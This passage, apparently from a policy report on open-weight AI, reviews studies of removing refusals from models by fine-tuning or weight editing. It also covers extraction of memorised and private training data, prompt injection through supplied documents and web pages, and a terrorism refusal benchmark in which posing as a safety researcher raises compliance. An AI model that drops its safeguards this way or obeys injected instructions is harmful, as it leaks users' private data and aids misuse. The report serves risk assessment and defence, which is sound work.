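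Training on one narrow task also partly worked. A model trained only to write poems from their titles could still produce recipes or biographies on request, and won about 23% of comparisons. Training on chess games did not work, with a win rate of 2.1%. The base model won 24.4% with three simple handwritten rules, which discouraged repetition, gradually made the model more likely to stop, and adjusted the probability of 15 words.

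Developers increasingly mix instructions into pretraining data, so a supposed base model may already have had instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Training on answers alone gave OLMo a win rate of 43.7%, almost the same as Llama 2's.

For a developer who publishes only a base model, the narrow training results matter most. A company with no interest in building an assistant may fine-tune the model to solve arithmetic problems and end up with one that follows instructions in general. It would be a mediocre assistant, but the developer could not count on outsiders leaving the model as it was.

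### Long tasks and specialised skills

The cheap methods work best on single questions, but adding a few example conversations to the training data can largely fix this weakness. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

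Lin and colleagues found the open models weak at mathematics and programming, with or without tuning, and say that tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of the task being tested, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps of reasoning. The specialised training produced much better results, so tuning can evidently teach more than style.

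That result counts against the strong form of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, but it does not show that adding skills takes a lot of data, since a thousand examples is still a small number. The difficulty is getting the right examples. For school mathematics this is easy because other people have already written them, but someone who wanted to train a model for a rare and harmful task would need to find examples of the task done well and be able to recognise them.

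None of these experiments tested the kind of work developers now train their best models to do, such as using software tools over many steps. The powerful open-weight releases that prompted the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A developer who withheld the tuned version of such a model would withhold much more than a conversational style. An outsider might be able to copy the skill from another model's outputs, as Taori and colleagues did with ordinary answers, but the studies of 2023 and 2024 don't show how well that would work or what it would cost. The claim that an outsider can turn a base model into the equivalent of its tuned version for a few hundred dollars is therefore well supported for short answers but largely untested for long tasks.

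### Knowledge and ability after refusals are gone

Refusals are easy to remove. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen examples and minutes of training can undo current methods of making a model resist misuse. How useful the model is afterwards matters more, because removing refusals might make it less accurate, as some jailbreaks do.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, addressed this with two families of instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Ideally they would have asked dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They used two separate measurements instead:

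effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The questions themselves are harmless. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when someone removes the refusals.

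The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Removing their refusals raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed their accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied 95% of the time, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give them scores of about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so the gap between scores before and after removal widens as models grow. Testing models with their refusals intact therefore reveals almost nothing about this growth.

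The widening partly results from the formula itself. Larger models know more, and once compliance is high, the score depends mostly on knowledge. The low end of the scale is also misleading, because a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 0.25 by guessing among four choices. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones used in their place. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates the danger if the model does worse on the dangerous questions.

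They also found that removing refusals by fine-tuning caused damage that the multiple-choice test had missed. The quality of written answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights directly without training, left quality about the same. An attacker who knows the methods can therefore avoid most of the damage.

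Doing this is somewhat harder with larger models. The group's software could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end processors. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers had to write separate code and use a compressed copy of the model, and they could not apply the second method. But if one person modifies a large model and shares the result, others don't have to repeat the work.

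### The largest comparison of tampered models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at a computing conference in August 2026, is the broadest test so far. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing the score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with Souly and colleagues' measure, which combines the model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answer.

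At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had no special defences. In a smaller set of trials on two larger models, the scores were 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B.

The limit on lost ability was necessary. When Hossain and colleagues maximised the harm score without it, one method reduced Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18% on the general test. The model still looked dangerous by its harm score, but it would have been much less useful to someone who wanted practical help. Careless tampering can ruin a model, so part of the attacker's work is trying enough settings to avoid that.

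The test of general ability had only 560 multiple-choice questions, which leaves a sampling error of about two percentage points on a typical score. It also does not measure instruction following directly. The researchers report that when the general score fell by a tenth or more, the IFEval score and three other measures usually fell by that much too. The general score is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but instruction following could still decline while the general score stays steady. To measure dangerous capability, the researchers rated the answers automatically, and no expert checked whether the instructions in them would work.

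People can also remove refusals by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the harm scores in this study with little loss of ability. A business that adapts an open-weight model and shares the result may unintentionally release a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, so far with little success. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with such defences. The best defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before tampering the defended model scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues repeat Casper and colleagues' observation that developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (updates of the weights), while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

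### Starting from the base model or the tuned one

An attacker can add instruction following and remove refusals in one step, because fine-tuning a base model on examples of compliance also teaches it to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues' 21 models included both base and tuned versions, so their study comes close to comparing a base model with a well-made model without refusals, which the earlier experiments on harmful requests had not done.

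Before tampering, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B scored 0.64 for harm and its base version scored 0.31. The researchers read the outputs and attributed the difference mainly to the base model's poor instruction following. After tampering, both models scored between 0.86 and 0.90, so the difference shrank from 0.33 to at most 0.04.

The other families showed only small and inconsistent differences. On average across the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-4B was more harmful than the tuned one, at 0.84 against 0.76. The tuned version refused more often and gave poorer answers to harmful requests. Among the Llama 3 models, the tuned versions were usually slightly more harmful because they gave better answers, but the difference was clear only at the smallest size.

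So it makes little difference which version the developer publishes if the user is prepared to fine-tune it, at least for single answers from models of this size. The difference can be large for people who use the model without modifying it. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B was twice as harmful as the base version because it had so little refusal training.

### Removing the knowledge before training

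Removing refusals exposes only what a model has already learned. If a developer removes a dangerous subject from the pretraining text, the model should be able to provide much less information about it, even without refusals. The developer has to do this early because, as Casper and colleagues point out, knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. The researchers filtered the training data in several stages to remove text related to biological threats. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

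The UK AI Security Institute describes the filtered models as more than 10 times better at resisting malicious fine-tuning than models with defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. If the best of those defences last for several hundred training steps, a tenfold improvement would mean several thousand steps. That would not stop a determined and well-funded team, but the team would need more than the few dozen examples that can teach a model to comply. To teach the model a missing subject, they would have to collect a large amount of technical text and know enough to choose it well.

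This protection also applies whichever version the developer publishes. The instruction-tuned model gets its knowledge from the base model, so neither has much knowledge of the missing subject. But refusal training protects only the version that received it.

Filtering protects less when the user supplies the missing information, which is why the filtered model could still answer questions when given a document. It removes facts about one subject but leaves the general ability to read, summarise and reason. Someone who has the right papers can therefore put them in the prompt, or connect the model to a search tool. This means filtering does more to stop a novice who doesn't know what to look for than an expert who can find the relevant papers.

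Instruction following probably matters more in this case than in the others, because a filtered model can't help by recalling the subject, as other models can, and has to work from the documents it is given. Instruction tuning makes a model better at doing what it is asked with those documents. None of these studies compared filtered base and tuned models on that kind of work.

The results also depend on what the developer filters out and how. OpenAI's researchers tested one version of filtering on gpt-oss in their worst-case fine-tuning tests and found it ineffective. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out toxic text or narrower scientific topics does not. A developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long, expensive training run.

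Even so, the Institute's researchers rate the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, along with audits in which outsiders have full access to the weights. Filtering seems less likely to work for hacking, because attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

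## Experiments on extracting private and memorised text

A language model can leak private text from the parts of its training text it has memorised, or from documents people give it during use, such as emails to summarise or company files to search. Instruction tuning usually makes memorised text harder to extract by simple methods, because a tuned model answers requests instead of continuing whatever text it receives. But attackers exploit instruction following to extract text from the supplied documents.

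### Discoverable and extractable memorisation

Researchers define memorisation in two main ways, which can give very different results for the same model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish them as follows:

- Discoverable memorisation means that the model produces a passage in response to the exact text that preceded it in the training data.
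- Extractable memorisation means that someone who cannot see the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce the passage.

Suppose a training text consists of an opening p followed by a passage x, and let Gen(p) be the model's output on prompt p. The passage is discoverable if Gen(p) = x, and extractable if Gen(q) = x for some prompt q that an outsider could construct.

A developer can easily test for discoverable memorisation because it has the training data, but extractable memorisation is closer to what an attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on GPT-Neo 6B, a base model with public training data, using about 16,600 passages from an earlier study. The model reproduced 5,010 of the passages when given their true openings. An attack that prompted the model with short random snippets of text recovered 1,799 of those 5,010, a little over a third, and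 another 618 that the first test had missed. Testing with true openings is therefore a useful guide to what an attacker could get, but not a strict upper limit.

Earlier attacks had looked much weaker, mainly because researchers had no quick way to check the outputs. In 2021, researchers who attacked GPT-2 confirmed only 600 memorised passages, checking them by hand with Google searches. Nasr and colleagues automated the check and counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (a token is a word or part of one) appeared verbatim in the training data. Apart from direct quotations, new news articles shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with older datasets, so a 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

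The researchers generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model. These sequences can overlap, so one long passage may account for many of them.

### The chatbot that seemed to leak almost nothing

The same attack failed on ChatGPT, at that time a version of GPT-3.5 tuned for conversation. Chat models reply to a prompt instead of continuing it, and may also decline to recite memorised text. Only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced were part of a memorised sequence, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model not tuned for conversation. The rate for the latter was more than 40 times as high.

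Nasr and colleagues then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce text resembling web pages. They spent $200 on API fees and recovered over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters long. With these prompts, ChatGPT produced memorised text about 150 times as often as under the earlier attack, and about three times as often as the model the paper calls ChatGPT's base model.

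The last comparison does not show that tuning makes a model leak more. OpenAI had not released the true base model, so the researchers substituted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which they acknowledge is also tuned. They also attacked it with the older method, but used a method on ChatGPT that they had discovered by working on ChatGPT. When they counted each distinct sequence only once, the two models leaked at similar rates.

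Another of their tests is better evidence about what tuning does. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked, gave each model everything but the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it could finish them. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. ChatGPT's low score is more striking because it had already produced every one of these passages in response to a different prompt. Because the passages were selected this way, the 75% is weak evidence about memorisation in general.

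A developer that tested only the chat version for memorised text before release would have found very little and could have concluded that the model was safe to publish. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the original base model might have been easy to audit, but outsiders could not try because it was not public.

### Prompts written as instructions

A year later, *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA* (Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2024) reported that instruction-tuned models revealed 12.4% more of their training text than base models did. The researchers studied tuned versions of LLaMA, including Alpaca and Vicuna, along with OLMo and Falcon models. A second language model wrote instructions intended to make the tuned model reproduce a particular passage. It wrote 24 versions at a time, and the researchers kept the one that worked best and repeated the process for three rounds.

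When Kassem and colleagues used the original openings as prompts, the tuned models revealed less than the base models, as in the completion test on ChatGPT. The tuned models revealed more only when prompted with the specially written instructions. In that comparison, the base models were given either the original openings or prompts from another optimisation method, so the 12.4% reflects the effects of both the tuning and the prompts.

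The measure also counts matches that aren't verbatim, because it finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the output and the real text, even with gaps between them. With the new prompts, the LLaMA-based models typically scored between 0.20 and 0.36, where 1 is a complete match. In a check on books, passages from the training data scored 0.233 and passages from other books scored 0.167. Most of the score therefore seems to come from ordinary similarity between texts on the same subject, and a smaller part from memorisation.

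An attacker who doesn't have the target passage would also struggle to repeat the experiment, because the researchers used the passage both to write the instructions and to choose the best one. They penalised instructions that repeated its wording, but an instruction can reveal a passage's content in other words. For attackers without the passage, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which prompts would work. It had an F1 score of 70%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses, and they describe it as a step towards practical attacks.

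Kassem and colleagues write that their result "does not imply" that tuned models are more vulnerable. They showed that a tuned model can store more memorised text than a test with the original openings reveals. This supports auditing a model with several methods, but it is weak evidence about which version is safer to publish.

### The same model before and after tuning

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison, since some developers publish both the base and chat versions. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, attacked Llama 2 70B and its chat version. They had noticed that memorised text tended to appear after a model had been very uncertain about several tokens in a row, so they optimised inputs to cause that uncertainty. They then counted how many of 500 outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from a collection of open training datasets.

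The base model leaked in 22.2% of outputs and the chat version in 1.2%. Further tuning, designed to weaken the chat behaviour, raised the chat version's rate to 3.0%. These percentages correspond to about 111, 6 and 15 outputs out of 500, so the difference between base and chat is clear, but the increase from further tuning is based on only about nine more outputs. The type of tuning also mattered, as tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data produced a verbatim rate of only 0.7%.

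Ko and colleagues give higher figures in their summary, 18.8% for Llama 3 70B Instruct and 10.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These figures allow up to 10 mismatched tokens, and the verbatim rates were 6.0% and 2.8%. The study did not test the base versions of these two models, so comparing the 18.8% with the 22.2% for Llama 2 does not show that tuning makes little difference.

Fine-tuning recovered much more text in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which tested three versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. The score is the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. The base model reached 92.0%, with matching passages of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After the researchers fine-tuned it to expand plot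 summaries into full passages, it scored between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested it on books by other authors, so the recovered text must already have been in the weights. In related experiments on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. They think this is because published prose resembles text from pretraining and restores the model's access to what it stored then.

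Several differences could explain why fine-tuning recovered so much more here than in Ko and colleagues' experiment. The model was nearly six times larger, and larger models generally memorise more. The researchers looked for particular books and had 100 attempts at each excerpt. A run of five words is also far easier to match than a run of 50 tokens. In the experiments on the other three models, where the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of matching words were in runs of five to nine words and only 6% in runs of 50 or more.

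The score is lenient, but chance accounts for only part of the overlap, since comparisons with unrelated books scored well below the fine-tuned models. Recall of some famous books was also extensive. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

### Prompts, measures and comparison models

The four studies do not contradict each other, because their percentages count different things. In the table, "tuned" means a conversational or instruction-tuned version of a model, tested with the simpler of the attacks described above.

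| Study | What the figure counts | Base or nearest substitute | Tuned | Tuned, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Share of output tokens in a verbatim run of 50 | 0.85% | 0.02% | About 3% |
| Kassem and colleagues, several models | Words in the same order as the target passage | Reference | Lower than base | 12.4% higher than base |
| Ko and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Share of outputs with a verbatim run of 50 tokens | 22.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
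| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book's words in matching runs of five or more | Up to 92.0% | 10.5–24.5% | 49.7–80.3% |

In every study, the tuned model leaked less than its comparison model under a simple attack. It leaked more when the researchers used an attack suited to it, but it exceeded the comparison model only in the first two studies. In both, the researchers had developed the stronger attack for tuned models and used other methods on the comparison model. Where they could test the base and tuned versions of the same open-weight model, the base version leaked more, even after they had fine-tuned the tuned version further.

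Pretraining text is probably easier to extract from a published base model than from an instruction-tuned one. Publishing only the instruction-tuned version gives some protection against people who use the model unmodified, but less against those willing to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is cheap, but the amount of text recovered varied greatly between the two studies that tried it.

### Personal data

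Most of this evidence concerns books and ordinary web text. Only one of the four studies, by Nasr and colleagues, measured leaks of personal information. They searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and checked whether these appeared in their collection of web text. They found real memorised details, belonging to dozens of people, in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real details.

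Kassem and colleagues used web pages, code, research papers and books. They present one of their tests as privacy auditing, but its passages came from the Harry Potter novels. Ko and colleagues matched outputs against open training data but did not count personal details separately. The leaked text they describe was often factual summaries, software descriptions or institutional prose. Liu and colleagues tested only books.

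Results for famous books may overstate the danger to an ordinary person. Models are much more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in training, and someone's home address might appear only once. Liu and colleagues found that more popular books were memorised more thoroughly (a correlation of 0.70). But a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a test for long runs alone could miss it. Liu and colleagues also cite two studies in which fine-tuning on data containing personal information similarly revived memorised text, so the effect is probably not limited to books.

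An attacker also has to recognise which outputs are memorised text. Nasr and colleagues tested a standard method that scores text by how predictable the model finds it. They checked its selections by hand on the web and found that, at the best settings, a little over 30% were memorised. That rate might satisfy someone collecting any personal details they can find, but it would be a poor basis for trusting a particular phone number.

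Another limitation of all these tests is that they can confirm a leak only by finding the same text somewhere else. Nasr and colleagues could recognise personal details only if those details appeared in their web datasets, where a determined person might have found them without the model. The marginal risk is therefore highest for text that was never public or has since been taken down, and outside researchers are least able to measure the risk for such text. A developer that trained on private records would have to search the outputs for those records itself.

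### Leaks of the tuning data

An instruction-tuned model can also leak the examples used to tune it, which are normally absent from a base model's training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* using OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers had published their tuning data. The attack requires control over the format of the model's input, which users always have with downloaded weights but normally lack with a closed model.

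The researchers judged leaks by meaning instead of exact wording. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and counted an output as memorised if its similarity to a real example was at least 0.95. Comparing the wording directly suggested that almost nothing had leaked. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such comparisons miss at least nine-tenths of the leaked data.

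One of their matches shows why the two methods disagree. The model reproduced a multiple-choice mathematics question with the same problem, correct answer and explanation as the original, but different wrong options. As training material, this version is as good as the original. The same standard would be far too loose for personal data, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Some leaks were verbatim, including questions from the reinforcement-learning stage. The researchers had not expected this, because that kind of training does not directly teach a model to reproduce its questions.

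The researchers tested whether the leaked data was useful by tuning OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and comparing it with a model tuned on the original data. The model tuned on extracted data did about as well on most of the eight tests and better on some. It fell furthest behind in instruction following, scoring 50% against the other model's 66%. The researchers suspected that the extracted data had too few examples for training that skill.

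Extraction most obviously harms the developer, whose tuning data may be valuable and secret. A competitor could use the extracted examples to tune its own base model, which adds to the cheap methods already available. Tuning data can also contain private text. OpenAI, for example, tuned InstructGPT partly on prompts from real customers. Barbero and colleagues did not look for personal information, so their results don't show how often a model tuned on real conversations would reveal it. Publishing only the base model would offer the clearest protection when a developer has tuned on private material.

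### Repeated attempts on downloaded weights

The rates in these experiments can look reassuringly low, but an attacker who has the weights can try as often as they like. If one attempt recovers a particular passage with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In a hypothetical example, a base model reproduces a particular private passage once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and its instruction-tuned version does so once in every 10,000.

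| Attempts | Base model, p = 0.001 | Tuned model, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | About 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 63% |

The tuned model looks much safer than the base model when an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on each. But with 10,000 attempts on the tuned model, the attacker is as likely to succeed as with 1,000 on the base model.

If a company served the tuned model and allowed each user 100 attempts a day (also an invented number), 10,000 attempts would take 100 days, whereas 1,000 would take 10. The company might notice the pattern and block the user. Nobody can impose such a limit on downloaded weights, so making the passage ten times less likely only means that the attacker needs about ten times as much computation, which may be trivial for a small model.

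Nasr and colleagues found about 590,000 different memorised sequences in the first billion tokens they generated with GPT-Neo 6B, and over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much. The number of sequences grew more slowly than the amount of text generated, but it was still rising after several hundred billion tokens.

The formula fails if the attacker keeps using a prompt that cannot lead to the passage, because the attempts are then not independent and more of them achieve nothing. More attempts also produce more false outputs to sort through. In the invented example, the tuned model gives one correct answer among about 10,000, which the attacker has to identify. Looking for repeated outputs may not help, since ChatGPT produced over 93% of its leaked passages only once. A low rate therefore protects an obscure fact about one person better than it protects a large dataset from someone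 who will accept any part of it.

### Documents supplied to a deployed model

Many products give a model private documents when it is used. In a retrieval system, for example, software searches a collection of files for material relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt. The documents never enter the weights, so downloading the model does not expose them. The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text the model reads, as in the experiment on insecure code.

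In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) measured how often six instruction-tuned open-weight models followed such instructions while writing questions and answers about documents, a common way to produce training data. The researchers inserted 17 types of instruction into the documents, and a judge decided whether each answer followed the inserted instruction instead of doing the requested task. An attacker would use the same weakness to obtain private text, although the experiment involved none. The researchers note that retrieval systems face the same risk when they draw on untrusted pages or uploads.

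Most combinations of model and instruction had compliance rates above 85%. One type of instruction conflicted directly with the user's request for a summary. There, compliance rose with size in the Qwen3 family:

| Model | Followed the inserted instruction |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% |

The researchers attribute the smallest model's resistance mainly to its inability to do what the inserted instruction asked. The 26% figure is therefore not evidence that this model was better at telling its user's instructions from an attacker's. A more capable model can carry out more requests from both users and attackers.

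However, when the inserted text contained an instruction to use a particular data format, compliance ranged from 31% to 98% across the six models and did not rise steadily with model size. The three Qwen3 figures are good evidence that greater ability does not protect a model from prompt injection, but they do not show that larger models are always easier to attack.

Alimaskina and colleagues did not test base models. Munir and colleagues found little difference between base and tuned models, but their result for unfinished code may not carry over to an assistant that reads email. In any case, a company that wants such an assistant will use a tuned model or tune one itself, so if a developer published only the base model, the weakness would probably return when the company tuned it.

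In *SILENT EGRESS*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found that malicious web pages made an assistant built on the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B send out private information in about 89% of 480 runs. They had put that information directly in the model's prompt, with only minimal instructions on how to behave. A carefully built product might leak much less often.

Deployers can reduce the risk without changing the weights. Lan and colleagues found that defences written into the prompt helped little, while restricting which sites the assistant could contact worked considerably better. Alimaskina and colleagues found that a simple filter that removed passages resembling instructions cut average compliance from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all the legitimate text. With two more elaborate filters based on language models, average compliance was 22% and 66%. The simple filter looks for fixed words and patterns,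 so an attacker who knew them could probably rephrase the instruction to evade it.

These attacks harm the model's deployer and the deployer's users and customers. Unlike someone who runs a model to commit a crime, a deployer has a strong incentive to keep the safeguards and add more.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack on ChatGPT 90 days before publishing it, which gave the company time to protect all its users at once. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded. Each deployer has to learn of the problem and then install a repaired version or build its own defence, and a small business that set up an assistant once and left it running may do neither.

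## Human trials and observed misuse

The experiments described so far score a model's output. To do harm with that output, a person has to understand it, notice its mistakes, obtain materials and carry out the work. A randomised trial can measure whether a model helps with some of this, but only on safe substitute tasks. Records of misuse involve real criminals, but include only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

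### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with difficult laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques.

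The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The researchers express the effect as a ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with language models / success rate without them

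A ratio above 1 means that the people with models did better.

| What the ratio compares | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three core tasks, from the pooled analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Succeeding at a typical task of this kind, from the pooled analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first interval is very wide because only nine people finished. It is consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

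The researchers added the pooled analysis afterwards to get around this problem. It combines all five tasks, including cell culture, where success was much more common (68.8% with models and 55.3% without), and gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task. Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest and consider an effect above 2.62-fold unlikely. A doubling is still possible, and it would be serious if the task were part of making a weapon.

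Completion rates also leave out partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and at 21 of them, a larger share of participants with models than without reached that step. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn such a lead into a finished result. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and then join the steps together, so the trial could overstate the practical help as easily as understate it.

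### Instruction following in the trial

The trial compared people who had language models with people who had none. All the models were finished assistants, so no group worked with a base model, and the researchers did not compare models that refused more with models that refused less. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, but any refusal training in the models themselves would have remained, so they were not helpful-only variants. The results therefore can't show how much of any help came from the models' knowledge, their instruction following or their willingness to answer.

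Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at it. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants with models requested the correct materials about as often as those without. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. For much of this work, then, inaccurate answers and a lack of manual skill seem to have been a problem more often than getting the model to answer. Novices would presumably have found a base model harder to use, but the trial data can't be used to estimate how much less often they would have succeeded.

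A trial that isolated instruction following would need at least three groups: one using only the internet, one using a base model, and one using a helpful-only variant of the same model. It would also need many more people. If 6.6% succeed without a model, a standard formula gives about 320 people per group, or nearly 1,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. With an easier task such as cell culture, about 200 per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in this trial, but the results would be weaker evidence of whether a novice could complete a dangerous project.

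All the models in the trial came from companies that keep their most advanced weights private. The results are still relevant to open-weight models, which were less than a year behind the best closed ones according to the *International AI Safety Report*, as cited in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). This makes the closed models of mid-2025 a reasonable stand-in for the best open-weight models of mid-2026, but probably not for later ones.

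### A benchmark of terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the second edition of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in October 2026. It tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes over 200 requests, each made in three ways: by someone who openly declares a terrorist purpose, by someone taking part in a clandestine operation, and by someone who claims to be a safety researcher. Other outlets report a total of 627 questions, which is consistent with 209 requests made in three ways each.

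Each model gets a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. It fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Three in five models failed, but the failure rate is a poor guide to how often models help, because a model could refuse 626 requests and still fail. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that a user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable answer just under 2% of the time. The rate rose to 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher, which a person with bad intentions can easily do.

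Open-weight and closed models scored similarly, according to CBS News, but closed models from the large companies did better on average, according to ENTER.CO, which drew on a WIRED report. In either case, publishing the weights does not by itself make a model refuse less. In the smaller pilot of July 2026, the two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

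All 13 models with their refusals removed failed the test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its refusals intact, and a modified copy scored about 3. Both versions are instruction-tuned, so the drop reflects a loss of refusal, with no evidence of a change in instruction following. The modified copy is less dangerous than a score near zero might suggest, because a model with 8 billion parameters contains much less knowledge than the largest ones, and the benchmark does not raise a model's score for lacking knowledge. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its test measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, "not whether a person could act on it".

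The pilot went a little further towards measuring marginal risk. *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's account of the pilot, describes nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. For comparison, the testers ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive subjects, 15 of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results.

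The organisation calls this uplift, but it compared two pieces of text, and nobody attempted a task with either. One answer per model is also a low threshold when each model gave about 90. Still, the comparison is a better response than a refusal rate to the common objection to such tests that the same information is already online. The pilot also found that 15% of answers began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content. A test that searched for refusal phrases would have counted many of these as safe.

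### Counts of modified copies

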